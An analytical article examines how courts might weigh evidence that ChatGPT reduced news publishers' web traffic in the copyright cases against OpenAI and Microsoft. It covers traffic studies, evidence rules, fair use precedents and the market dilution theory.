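If adopters' visits fall from 10 a month to 8 and other people's fall from 10 to 9, the estimated effect of ChatGPT is a loss of one visit a month. The change in other people's visits shows what would probably have happened to adopters' visits without ChatGPT. An election, a war or a change in Google's search rankings doesn't change the estimate if it affects both groups equally.

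That is a big advantage over a site's total traffic, in which Google's effect and ChatGPT's are hard to separate. *OpenAI denied US discovery over Google impact on New York Times' traffic* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2025) reports that OpenAI, hoping to learn more about Google's share, asked to extend the period for which it could demand evidence to May 2024, when AI Overviews launched, but a magistrate judge refused. We can't infer from the refusal when Goldfarb's data end, because he could have bought records of people's browsing from a measurement company.

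His result for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept is much weaker. He had no data on individuals, so he had to estimate what each site's traffic would have been without ChatGPT. One widely shared investigation can double a small site's traffic for a month, which makes a loss of 5 or 10 percent very hard to detect.

### How a real loss could go undetected

OpenAI's brief says the plaintiffs' experts criticize Goldfarb's analysis but doesn't give their reasons. The cautions described here are general ones about studies of this type, and the experts may not have raised them.

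The most basic limitation of these studies is sample size. Suppose the data cover 5,000 people who adopted ChatGPT and 5,000 who did not, and they visit a newspaper's site twice a month on average. Most never visit and a few visit every day, so the change in one person's monthly visits might have a standard deviation of 15. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect would then be about 0.6 visits either way, or 30 percent of the average. Narrowing that margin to 3 percent of the average would take about 480,000 people in each group.

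The loss among ChatGPT users is probably smaller than 30 percent. Ahrefs' estimates of searches and prompts imply that ChatGPT reduces a publisher's visits by roughly 1 to 3 percent. If a fifth of a newspaper's readers use ChatGPT, and they visit as often as other readers, a 2 percent loss overall means a 10 percent loss among those users. The imaginary study with 10,000 people would usually fail to detect a loss of that size, so its author could truthfully report finding no effect.

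The meaning of "no impact" therefore depends on how precise the estimate is. An estimate of zero with an interval of 2 percent either way would rule out any loss worth suing over, while an interval of 30 percent either way would rule out only a collapse. Goldfarb's data were too thin for two of the five plaintiffs, which suggests that his data were limited, but The Times has far more readers than The Intercept, so his estimate for The Times could still be precise.

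People who adopted ChatGPT early may also differ from everyone else. Reading more news wouldn't by itself bias the result, because the method compares each person with their own past. But the result would be biased if the two groups' reading would have changed differently even without ChatGPT. For example, someone who starts a research job may begin using ChatGPT and reading more news in the same month. If the job would have raised their visits from 20 to 24, and using ChatGPT reduces them by four, their visits stay at 20 and the data show no decline.

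The error can also overstate how much ChatGPT reduces visits. People may try new tools in months when they are online more than usual, and their browsing then returns to normal. A careless analyst would attribute that drop to ChatGPT. Researchers usually check for these problems by testing whether the two groups' visits moved in parallel before anyone adopted ChatGPT.

When adopters start out as heavier readers, even the choice between counting visits and counting percentages can change the answer:

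| | Visits before | Visits after | Change in visits | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 20 | 17 | −3 | −15% |
| Other people | 10 | 8 | −2 | −20% |

Adopters lost one more visit than other people did, which suggests that ChatGPT reduced visits to the site, but they lost a smaller percentage of their visits, which suggests that ChatGPT increased them. Both calculations are correct, so the analyst has to decide whether adopters would have lost two visits without ChatGPT, as other people did, or a fifth of their visits.

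Some people in the comparison group may use ChatGPT on their phones, which software on a home computer can't detect. If ChatGPT cuts its users' visits by 10 percent, and 30 percent of the comparison group started using it on their phones at about the same time, the measured difference would be only 7 percent.

ChatGPT can also reduce visits by people who never use it. A newspaper that loses advertising revenue might publish fewer articles or put more of them behind a paywall, which gives everyone less reason to visit. Since adopters and non-adopters would both visit less, comparing the two groups would subtract this loss along with the effects of elections and Google.

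The period a study covers matters because early versions of ChatGPT were a poor substitute for a newspaper. In its October brief, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can discuss current news because it can browse, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If ChatGPT had no effect for 18 months and then cut its users' visits by 10 percent for the next six, the average loss over the two years would be 2.5 percent. An analysis that stopped in early 2024 might miss the effect completely.

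Total visits to a site include many that ChatGPT can't replace. The Times offers games and recipes as well as news, and people who visit to play Wordle are unlikely to use ChatGPT instead. If half of a site's visits were for games and half for news, a 10 percent drop in news visits would reduce total visits by only 5 percent.

### The other side's experts, and Microsoft's

OpenAI responds to the criticism by saying that the plaintiffs' experts "have presented no empirical analysis of their own" showing that ChatGPT reduced traffic. According to OpenAI, these experts say that ChatGPT substitutes for news content because it satisfies people's demand for information. That explains how publishers could lose readers, but it isn't an estimate of how many they lost.

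This complaint is reasonable, because researchers can get records of individual households' browsing, and several academic papers use them. With five companies' lawyers paying for the work, the plaintiffs could presumably have commissioned a study like Goldfarb's. They may have decided it would be too imprecise to help them, or worried that it would find no effect.

If Goldfarb's confidence interval runs from a 30 percent loss to a 30 percent gain, he hasn't ruled out harm, and a critic can point this out without offering a rival estimate. PayAuthors reports that the publishers' October opposition also argues that the defendants have to prove the absence of market harm. If that is correct, an imprecise result is mainly a problem for OpenAI.

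Microsoft makes a stronger claim than OpenAI. It told the judge there was "no evidence of market substitution for their works", according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). Its supporting papers include declarations from Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, and On Amir, a marketing professor at the University of California, San Diego. PPC Land lists them as witnesses on economic and consumer issues, but doesn't report their findings. Tucker studied a similar question in a 2017 paper with Lesley Chiou on sites that collect news from many publishers.

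Microsoft's statement is hard to reconcile with Satya Nadella's testimony that chatbots had replaced some visits. The statement may depend on the words "for their works". Since copyright doesn't protect facts, Microsoft could concede that a chatbot's answer replaced a visit but deny that the answer replaced the work.

### What happened when publishers blocked AI bots

Academic researchers have studied the related question of whether publishers gain or lose readers by blocking AI companies' bots. In the April 2026 revision of a paper first posted in December 2025, Zhao and Berman estimate that blocking reduced visits to large publishers by about 7 percent.

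The paper's main sample of 30 sites includes The Times, Ziff Davis's IGN, CNN, the BBC, ESPN and the gossip site TMZ. Zhao and Berman used daily visit estimates from Similarweb and Semrush, and Comscore's records of desktop browsing by a panel of US households from 2022 to 2024. They dated the blocks using the HTTP Archive, which keeps old copies of websites' robots.txt files.

Publishers began blocking AI bots in mid-2023, and about three-quarters of the sample eventually blocked one of OpenAI's. Because they did so at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare sites that had just put up a block with sites that hadn't yet done so or never did. This is difference-in-differences again, with publishers instead of readers. The two researchers stopped this analysis before May 2024 so that AI Overviews wouldn't distort it. The estimates cover the first six weeks after a block, and are converted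 here from logarithms to percentages:

| Source of visit data | Change in weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore's household panel | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

Blocking bots reduces bot visits, so a measurement company that counts some bots as people would report a fall even if human visits hadn't changed. The Comscore panel avoids this problem because it records only what households open. Its estimate is close to the others, though the interval includes zero.

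The agreement between the three sources is limited evidence that the blocks reduced traffic, because they measured the same publishers in the same weeks and would all record an unrelated loss that happened to follow the blocks. With a different statistical method, the Comscore estimate shrinks to about 2 percent.

Zhao and Berman tried to rule out such coincidences. Recent drops in traffic didn't predict which publishers would block AI bots, and 19 of the 24 that blocked one changed nothing else in their robots.txt files. The researchers also assigned the publishers random blocking dates 50 times, and none of these fake dates produced a loss as large as the real ones did.

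Even so, a 7 percent loss of visits within six weeks is surprisingly large. Chatbots sent very few readers to publishers in 2023, so losing their links can't explain it. Zhao and Berman think it's more likely that chatbots mentioned publishers less often if they had blocked the chatbots' crawlers, and that people who didn't see a newspaper's name were less likely to visit it later. But a block in 2023 couldn't remove articles from a model that OpenAI had already trained, and most ChatGPT conversations weren't about the news. Occasional mentions would have to be remarkably effective at prompting later visits for this to explain the loss.

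The sample is also small and varied. Only six of the 30 sites never blocked an AI bot, and a big news event can affect ESPN and The Wall Street Journal very differently. In a wider sample, the estimate is −3.4 percent for publishers ranked 51st to 100th by traffic and slightly positive for those ranked 101st to 500th, but neither is clearly different from zero. After about 20 weeks, the loss in the main sample is no longer statistically significant.

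The study compares publishers that let the bots in with publishers that keep them out, while ChatGPT exists for both groups. It doesn't show how many readers any of them would have if ChatGPT didn't exist. If the 7 percent figure is right, OpenAI could argue that being in ChatGPT brings a publisher readers, but that publisher could still have fewer readers than it would without ChatGPT. The same can happen with Google's summaries.

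The comparison may also count some losses twice. When one newspaper blocks the bots, ChatGPT may cite its competitors instead. If that newspaper's visits fall by 3.5 percent and its competitors' rise by 3.5 percent, the difference is 7 percent, although publishers as a group haven't lost any visits.

The paper also provides less direct evidence about ChatGPT's overall effect. It dates the early-2023 drop in the 30 sites' total visits to January 16, less than two months after ChatGPT's launch. But it also finds a rise of similar size in September 2022. The US midterm elections and a soccer World Cup took place that autumn, and the sample includes several sports sites, so the January drop may reflect the end of a busy few months. The researchers adjusted for usual seasonal differences, but that wouldn't remove the effects of events like these.

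Zhao and Berman also found that, compared with retailers' sites, news sites added about 50 percent more advertising and tracking components to their pages after ChatGPT's launch. Extra ads could help sustain revenue as visits fall, but they could also annoy readers into leaving. In that case, publishers' own response to losing visits would have caused some of the decline.

### Wikipedia and smaller sites

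There is better evidence that ChatGPT replaces visits to reference pages. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Creative Approach Behind Penske's AI Lawsuit* (2025) describes a study by researchers at Columbia Business School, MIT and Dartmouth. It found that Wikipedia had lost a significant number of visitors since ChatGPT's launch, and that the losses were greatest for articles resembling what ChatGPT would write on the same topic. (The description fits *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Lyu, Siderius and colleagues.)

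The difference between articles is more informative than the overall fall in Wikipedia's visits. The articles most like ChatGPT's answers lost the most visits, as we would expect if people were using ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia. There is no obvious reason why a lower Google ranking or more time spent on TikTok would affect those articles most.

The comparison isn't conclusive, because the Wikipedia articles most like ChatGPT's answers may have something else in common. ChatGPT probably gives its most Wikipedia-like answers on well-documented subjects with settled facts, and Google can also answer questions about these on its own results page. The comparison also shows only how much more some articles lost than others, so if the articles least like ChatGPT's answers lost readers to it too, the total loss was larger than the difference between the two groups.

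Among the plaintiffs, the result matters most to Ziff Davis, whose health guides resemble encyclopedia articles. But a drop in visits to Everyday Health could be hard to see in a total for all of Ziff Davis's sites, which include the video game review site IGN.

A study closer to Goldfarb's in design did find an effect. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (2025), by Padilla, Lam and colleagues, looked at how people's browsing changes when they adopt chatbots like ChatGPT. According to Zhao and Berman, it found that adopters use traditional search engines less and visit smaller websites less often.

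This is compatible with Goldfarb's result for The Times. Readers often go directly to a well-known newspaper but tend to find a small site through search, so they are less likely to find it if they stop searching. However, Goldfarb's data on individuals did not cover the two smallest news plaintiffs, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. If the pattern holds for news, these were the plaintiffs most likely to lose readers to ChatGPT.

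### Why DCN's figure and Goldfarb's can both be true

DCN measured a trend, or how much an audience changed over two years. Goldfarb estimated an effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without ChatGPT. One doesn't determine the other. In this table, each site starts with 100 visits from future ChatGPT users and 100 from other people:

| | Visits from ChatGPT users | Visits from other people | Trend in total visits | Effect of ChatGPT |
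|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 100 → 75 | 100 → 75 | −25% | None |
| Site B | 100 → 105 | 100 → 110 | +7.5% | 5 visits lost |

Site A has lost a quarter of its visits, but visits from ChatGPT users fell at the same rate as visits from everyone else, so something other than ChatGPT must have caused the decline. Site B is growing, but would have grown faster without ChatGPT. An industry full of sites like A would produce both DCN's figure and Goldfarb's finding.

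People on both sides infer causes from trends. In the Axios newsletter, Fischer attributes the fall in visits to top news sites to tech companies steering people away from search and toward AI, but the accompanying Similarweb series would look the same if readers had left for other reasons. OpenAI makes the opposite mistake when it cites The Times's record revenue and subscriber numbers as evidence that ChatGPT did no harm, since The Times might have grown more without ChatGPT.

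The two figures also cover different publishers. DCN described the audiences of leading US online publishers, while Goldfarb studied five companies, of which only The Times belongs to DCN. Visits to The Times have held steady, which is consistent with visits falling by a quarter elsewhere in the industry.

Goldfarb looked only for readers who left because of ChatGPT, while DCN's total also includes those who left because Facebook showed them less news, Google answered their questions, or they were tired of politics.

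The two figures would conflict only if someone claimed that ChatGPT caused most of the decline. If a fifth of a site's readers used ChatGPT during DCN's period, and ChatGPT caused half of a 25 percent fall in unique visitors, about 62 percent of those users must have stopped visiting the site (12.5 ÷ 20). Visiting less often would not lower the count unless they visited less than once a month. The assumed fifth is well above the peak of about 8 percent in Shi and colleagues' desktop records, but phones would raise the share.

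A change that large would be visible even in a fairly small sample. So if Goldfarb's data run into 2025, his result is good evidence that ChatGPT did not cause half of such a fall at The Times, the Daily News group or Ziff Davis, even if his confidence interval is wide. It is much weaker evidence against a 10 percent drop in visits among ChatGPT's users, which would reduce those publishers' total traffic by about 2 percent.

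## What the court can do with the figures

Judge Stein can use DCN's visitor figure as background, but not as proof that OpenAI or Microsoft harmed the news plaintiffs. DCN isn't a party to the case, and its amicus brief isn't testimony. Even if a witness swore to the figure, it wouldn't prove harm, because some kinds of lost readers don't count as harm under copyright law, and the figure doesn't separate readers who left because of the defendants' copying from those who left for other reasons.

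### Why an amicus brief isn't evidence

Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs summary judgment, a party who says that a fact is disputed or undisputed has to cite material in the record, such as documents, depositions and sworn declarations. The other side can object that the material could not be presented to a jury in any form. Local rules in Stein's district also require each party seeking summary judgment to list its facts in numbered paragraphs, each with a citation to evidence. The opponent answers paragraph by paragraph, and the court may treat a properly supported fact as admitted if the opponent doesn't dispute it.

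OpenAI devotes three paragraphs of its list to Goldfarb's finding that ChatGPT had no effect on visits. The preceding paragraph quotes the plaintiffs' expert on what happened to the plaintiffs' traffic. Only the parties file such lists, so DCN has none.

An expert witness normally has to give the other side a report with the data and methods, answer its lawyers' questions under oath, and survive any challenge to the reliability of the work. So the plaintiffs have presumably seen details of Goldfarb's study that the public brief leaves out. OpenAI's lawyers have had no chance to ask whoever compiled DCN's figure which publishers and months it covers.

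Stein's approval of the 56 amicus briefs only allowed the groups to file them. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) points out that amicus filings argue for an outcome rather than presenting evidence. The Wikimedia Foundation's motion cites an earlier decision for the view that a good amicus brings a fresh perspective to an unsettled question of law. DCN's views on fair use may do that, but a count of website visitors doesn't address a question of law.

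A judge can accept some facts without evidence by taking judicial notice of them. Under Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the fact must be beyond reasonable dispute, either because it is generally known locally or because anyone can check it in a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question. The month OpenAI launched ChatGPT qualifies, but a one-quarter fall in unique visitors doesn't, because the companies that measure publishers' traffic disagree about how much it fell. Stein could take notice that DCN made the claim, but not that the claim is true.

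Rule 201 covers only facts about the particular dispute, such as whether ChatGPT took readers from the Chicago Tribune. Judges have more freedom with legislative facts, the general facts that help them decide what the law should be. Stein could properly use DCN's figure as one. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said that judges should consider the public benefits of the copying when they assess its effect on the market. OpenAI says over a billion people use its models. If publishers are losing readers and revenue, there may be less reporting in future for those people to read and for the models to use. But Stein would be relying on an untested number, and later courts might cite the opinion as if the number were a finding.

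Judge Stein needs an industry figure less than the public does, because he can read the traffic figures for the plaintiffs' own sites. PPC Land notes that those figures are redacted in the public versions of the briefs.

The record also includes statements that can be used against the company that made them. The publishers can use the remark by ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, that OpenAI's products are largely substitutive. OpenAI can use Ziff Davis's reports to investors. OpenAI says that Ziff Davis did not believe, as of the 2024 fiscal year, that generative AI had materially hurt its business, and did not name generative AI as a material risk in its 2025 annual report. Neither side made DCN's statement, so if one party offered it to prove that traffic fell, the other could object that it is hearsay.

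The publishers could have avoided that problem by having an expert present the same data. But both sides had already moved for summary judgment by the time DCN filed in late October, and opponents tend to contest new expert evidence at that stage.

OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Stein to bar the book authors from relying on "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books", a study of AI-generated books by the authors' expert Tuhin Chakrabarty and others. They also asked Stein to strike a supplemental report by another of the authors' experts, Michael Lasinski. Stein granted both requests on October 6 in a single paragraph, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). The judge noted that nobody opposed the motion, because the authors had given up the paper four days earlier.

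That order is a weak precedent for excluding other studies of market harm. It covers only the book cases, and Stein did not decide who had paid for the paper. Still, the defendants were able to challenge the paper's funding and get sworn denials, whereas they have no comparable way to question DCN about its figure.

How much a disputed fact matters also depends on whose motion Stein is considering, because he has to view the evidence in the way most favorable to the side opposing the motion. Goldfarb's study could therefore be strong enough to help OpenAI defeat the publishers' motion but too weak to win OpenAI's own. The book authors' case may involve fewer factual disputes, because the Authors Guild says the court will decide it on a stipulated factual record, meaning facts the parties have agreed on.

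### Readers who only wanted a fact

When the ChatGPT user asked what time Hurricane Helene would make landfall, a newspaper may have lost a visit and the advertising revenue from it. OpenAI argues that copyright law doesn't protect the newspaper from this loss, because nobody can own a fact such as the time of a hurricane's landfall.

*Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 decision of the Second Circuit, strongly supports that position. Google had scanned millions of books so that people could search them and see short snippets. The court accepted that a snippet could lead an author to lose a sale, and gave the example of a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. The student searches Google Books, sees the year 1921 in a snippet from a biography, and no longer needs the book. The court held that this kind of loss doesn't matter under the fourth factor, because the biographer's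 copyright doesn't cover the date. It also held that losing some sales isn't enough, because the effect on the work's market has to be "meaningful or significant".

The Google decision binds Stein, and it fits the hurricane question well. But Google designed its snippets to be a poor substitute for a book. It permanently hid parts of every book and showed no snippets from dictionaries and cookbooks, where a single snippet might be all a reader wants. A short news story is more like a dictionary entry than a biography, because the first paragraph often contains everything the reader came for. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, also argues in its amicus brief that the Google decision is distinguishable.

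In April 2025, Judge Stein applied the rule about facts to one of these plaintiffs, the Center for Investigative Reporting, and dismissed its claim that ChatGPT's abridgments of its articles were infringing. As OpenAI emphasizes, Stein held that two works aren't similar enough to infringe if they share only facts and ideas.

The publishers might have done better with a doctrine called hot-news misappropriation. In 1918, the Supreme Court stopped a rival news agency from taking the Associated Press's fresh reports, even though copyright did not cover the facts in them. But in the same April 2025 opinion, Stein dismissed the misappropriation claims in the news cases. The court can therefore count the hurricane reader only under copyright law.

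On retrieval, the publishers' most helpful precedent is probably *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, which Judge Denise Cote of the same Manhattan court decided in 2013. Meltwater monitored news sites for paying customers and sent them excerpts of articles that matched their search terms, usually including the headline and the opening sentence. Meltwater said it was a kind of search engine, but Cote rejected its fair use defense, partly because its customers clicked through to the article only 0.08 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Google News.

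The low click rate was evidence that Meltwater's customers were reading the excerpts instead of the articles. According to Microsoft's data, people clicked links to the publishers' sites far less often in its chatbot than in ordinary search, so the publishers can make the same argument. Cote's reasoning doesn't require measuring the total number of readers lost.

In Associated Press v. Meltwater, Meltwater had sent its customers the Associated Press's own sentences. If it had told them in its own words that a storm would arrive at 11 p.m., the Associated Press would have had a much weaker case. ChatGPT is supposed to answer in its own words. The Meltwater decision also doesn't bind Stein, because it came from another trial judge. OpenAI cites it only in a footnote, on whether publishers gave permission for Browse by not blocking it.

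*Meltwater* also involved lost license fees. Other monitoring services paid the Associated Press for a license, so Meltwater deprived it of a fee by not paying. OpenAI pays some publishers, including the Associated Press, and the plaintiffs can cite those deals as evidence that a licensing market exists. According to Kang, more of the 56 amicus briefs addressed licensing than any other issue. If Stein accepts that AI companies' failure to pay for licenses is a market harm, the publishers can win the fourth factor without showing that anyone stopped visiting their sites.

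Sag (2026) disagrees in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. He argues that a license bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit doesn't establish a wider market, and he thinks licensing content at internet scale is impossible. Inferring a market from such licenses also risks circular reasoning, because a company owes a fee for copying only if the copying isn't fair use.

### Readers who wanted the article retold

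Suppose Mother Jones publishes a 9,000-word investigation of a prison, based on a year of interviews, and someone asks ChatGPT to retell it in detail. ChatGPT responds with 1,500 words that follow the article's order and include its best scenes. The magazine has a much better claim for the loss of this reader.

In October 2025, Stein allowed the book authors to proceed with a similar claim, in a ruling that involved ChatGPT's summaries of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. Smith's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* dates the ruling to October 27. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* quotes Stein's view that a detailed summary could infringe by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". Stein was deciding at an early stage whether the case could continue, so he did not find that the summaries infringed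 or consider whether they were fair use.

Martin invented his plot and characters, but the prison's guards and inmates are real, so anyone may report what they did, even if Mother Jones discovered it. The magazine owns its wording and, to some extent, its choice and arrangement of the facts.

The Second Circuit dealt with this problem in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999). Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese newspaper articles, and the court found that most of the abstracts before it infringed because they followed the originals almost sentence by sentence. An abstract that reported the same facts in a different structure did not infringe. Whether ChatGPT's retelling of the prison story infringes could likewise depend on how closely it followed the article.

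OpenAI says verbatim copying is extremely rare. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the plaintiffs' articles and found 24 cases, or about one in 830,000. The longest passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words long. This is good evidence that people aren't using ChatGPT to read newspaper articles word for word, but it isn't much evidence about close paraphrase. Comline's abstracts were in English and the articles were in Japanese, so a search for matching words would have found nothing.

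A better test would compare a sample of ChatGPT answers that used the plaintiffs' articles with their sources. Reviewers could then estimate how many answers gave a few facts and how many retold the article. OpenAI has produced the conversation logs, so the parties may have the material to do this. A count of visitors can't distinguish the two kinds of answer, because it records one missing visit whether the reader got a few facts or a retelling of the article.

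Shorter news stories also raise the question of merger, a doctrine under which copyright doesn't protect a sentence if there are very few ways to express its idea. "Helene will make landfall tonight" is probably such a sentence. But in September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that copyright protects the brief summaries of legal points that editors write for the legal database Westlaw. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong. The ruling doesn't bind Stein, but the publishers can cite it as an example of a court protecting short, factual writing.

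### Who has to prove market harm

Fair use is a defense, so the defendants must prove it. In the Second Circuit, a copyright owner may have to identify the market at issue, but the copier then has to show that the use doesn't harm that market.

In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit ruled for four publishers that had sued the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, for scanning printed books and lending out the digital copies for free. The Archive's experts had analyzed sales and lending data and found no harm to the publishers, who offered no comparable study. The court found the Archive's data unconvincing and thought it obvious that free digital copies would replace paid ones if this kind of lending became widespread.

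The Archive's position in *Hachette* was much like OpenAI's. After that decision, OpenAI's complaint that the plaintiffs have no study of their own carries less weight, and Stein could reject Goldfarb's study without anything to replace it.

However, the Archive lent out entire books, which makes substitution easy to infer. It's much less obvious that a two-sentence answer about a hurricane replaces anything copyright protects. The prison story is closer to *Hachette*, but even then the reader gets a retelling rather than the article itself.

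Some courts are stricter with copyright owners who lack evidence. In April 2026, in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, the Third Circuit held that a website had probably shown fair use when it republished technical standards, written by ASTM, that are part of building codes. *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, an article by the law firm Sterne Kessler, attributes the result to ASTM's failure to prove that the website was usurping its market. ASTM had to show that it was likely to win because it was seeking an injunction before trial. Still, a publisher that relies entirely on the defendant's burden of proof is taking a risk.

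In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court said that once a copyright owner shows a reasonable probability that the infringement caused a loss of revenue, the infringer has to show that the loss would have happened anyway. The Nation had printed a few hundred words of former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, and Time magazine then canceled its deal to publish an excerpt and refused to pay the remaining $12,500.

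Time's canceled payment was a specific loss with an obvious cause, but DCN's figure covers an entire industry over two years in which Facebook sent publishers fewer readers and Google introduced AI Overviews. That figure alone doesn't establish a reasonable probability that OpenAI caused a loss at the Chicago Tribune.

### Connecting a decline to one company's copying

The Copyright Act requires judges to consider "the effect of the use" on the market for the copyrighted work. The use is a particular act of copying by a particular defendant, and the work is an article rather than a website. Estimating that effect from DCN's figure requires excluding readers who left for reasons other than AI products, those who left for other companies' AI products, and those whose departure was unrelated to the copying at issue.

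The table shows how quickly the numbers can shrink for an imaginary newspaper that starts with a million visits a month. It assumes that visits fell by the same percentage as DCN's unique visitors and that ChatGPT caused a loss of 2 percent, which is within the range that Ahrefs' search volumes imply. The last two rows use invented proportions, three-quarters and one-tenth, because nobody has published real ones.

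| Visits lost | Number | Share of original visits |
|---|---|---|
| For any reason | 250,000 | 25% |
| To ChatGPT | 20,000 | 2% |
| To ChatGPT answers that used Browse | 15,000 | 1.5% |
| To Browse answers that closely retold an article | 1,500 | 0.15% |

In this example, at most the 1,500 visits in the last row count against Browse if OpenAI is right about facts, but all 15,000 count if the publishers are right that retrieval replaces their articles. This legal disagreement changes the count by a factor of ten, which is more than any plausible error in measuring the newspaper's traffic.

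Lost visits are also more relevant to retrieval than to training, since a model without web access can't tell anyone about today's hurricane.

The publishers could reply that Browse would be useless without a trained model to read the pages and write the answer, so training is partly responsible for every reader that ChatGPT takes. This describes the technology correctly, but courts assess each use separately. The Justice Department urged Stein to do so in the statement it filed in September, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The department wants judges to separate the copying inside a company during training from what the product shows the public. Under this approach, training isn't infringement unless some distinct use substitutes for protected expression, and a lost reader would be evidence about the chatbot's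 answers.

The statement is the government's opinion as an outsider and, like DCN's brief, does not bind Stein. Wikimedia also separates the two, but it is much less favorable to OpenAI on retrieval. Wikimedia argues in its motion that neither side has explored how retrieval disturbs "the flow of information between human authors and audiences". Rijo doubts that both sides have neglected the subject. DCN is trying to measure something close to this disturbance, but Wikimedia mainly wants chatbots to follow the license on its articles, which requires credit to the source.

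Sag's brief mostly supports OpenAI on training. Sag denies that the authors or publishers have shown any harm from ChatGPT replacing their protected expression, but accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in some circumstances. The term presumably covers output that replaces a work for readers without reproducing its text. If Stein adopted that idea, the detailed retelling of the prison investigation would be a likely example.

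Other briefs for the news plaintiffs make broader arguments about competition. Hendrix lists the same docket entry for the News/Media Alliance and ProPublica, which suggests that the trade group and the nonprofit newsroom filed together. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, argues that unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem, an argument that doesn't depend on how many readers publishers have lost so far.

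The plaintiff in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* had much more direct evidence of losing customers to the defendant than an industry's traffic figures provide. ROSS had trained a legal search engine on material based on thousands of Westlaw's summaries, and Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that this use was not fair. According to the opinion, ROSS ran ads comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms switched from Westlaw to ROSS.

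The Third Circuit's ruling for Thomson Reuters may encourage the news plaintiffs, who have broadly similar evidence in Turley's remark and Microsoft's click rates. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that it was the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. But ROSS's product only returned passages from judicial opinions and generated no new text. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

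ROSS also sold lawyers essentially the same service as Westlaw. ChatGPT does many things that a newspaper doesn't, which makes it harder to argue that a typical user is a lost subscriber.

### Market dilution

The theory of market dilution would let the publishers avoid some of these problems. Under that theory, readers lost to competing AI output count even if the output copies nothing that copyright protects, so the reader in the hurricane example could count.

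The theory first appeared in a court opinion in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Judge Vince Chhabria decided in San Francisco in June 2025. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading pirated copies of their books and training its models on them. Chhabria reasoned that a model trained on novels could produce so many new ones that people would buy fewer of the originals, and that this harm would often defeat a fair use defense. But the authors had presented no meaningful evidence of it, so Meta won.

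Chhabria, the judge most sympathetic to the dilution argument, wrote that courts have to decide cases on the parties' evidence and not on a general understanding of AI. He would therefore probably have wanted much more evidence than DCN's figure.

Because Meta won, the discussion of dilution wasn't necessary to the result, and other courts don't have to follow it. Sag stresses this point and agrees with the Justice Department that the dilution theory is wrong. Two days before Chhabria's ruling, William Alsup, a judge in the same court, rejected a similar argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Alsup compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing books.

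The Authors Alliance makes the same objection in more legal terms. It calls dilution "ordinary competition", Kang reports, and argues that the fourth factor protects authors from substitutes for their own expression, not from new works that appeal to the same readers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation gives the example of romance readers who choose AI-assisted novels over *Bridgerton*. It argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote *Bridgerton*, couldn't stop a human rival from publishing a similar romance, so copyright shouldn't let her stop the AI-assisted novels either.

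Supporters of the theory can answer that a human rival doesn't need to copy millions of books first. A flood of machine-written books could also do far more damage than any one author, and the Association of American Publishers warns that publishers will lose revenue and visibility to it. The Authors Alliance replies that a rule made for AI would spread beyond AI. This concern is serious because human authors also learn by reading their competitors, and a later court might struggle to explain why the rule shouldn't cover them.

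Another problem is that dilution harms everyone at once. If OpenAI had left one newspaper out of its training data, ChatGPT could still write roughly as many articles as it does now. Sag calls such harms speculative and collective, and argues that individual copyrights are a poor fit for them. DCN's figure has the same weakness as evidence because it describes what happened to an industry, not how copying one publisher's articles affected that publisher.

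It's also unclear how dilution would work for news. AI-written novels can fill an online bookstore and push other novels down the page, but a chatbot's answer about a hurricane goes to one person and isn't sold alongside newspapers. Publishers could make a stronger case against websites that use AI to rewrite the news in bulk. They would need evidence that readers had moved to those sites, and a drop in traffic doesn't show where readers went.

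### A traffic case that failed

Penske Media, which publishes Variety, The Hollywood Reporter and Rolling Stone, has already sued Google over lost traffic, saying that the summaries in AI Overviews had reduced referrals from search. By the end of 2024, Penske's revenue from affiliate links, which pay a publisher when a reader buys a product, had fallen by more than a third from its peak.

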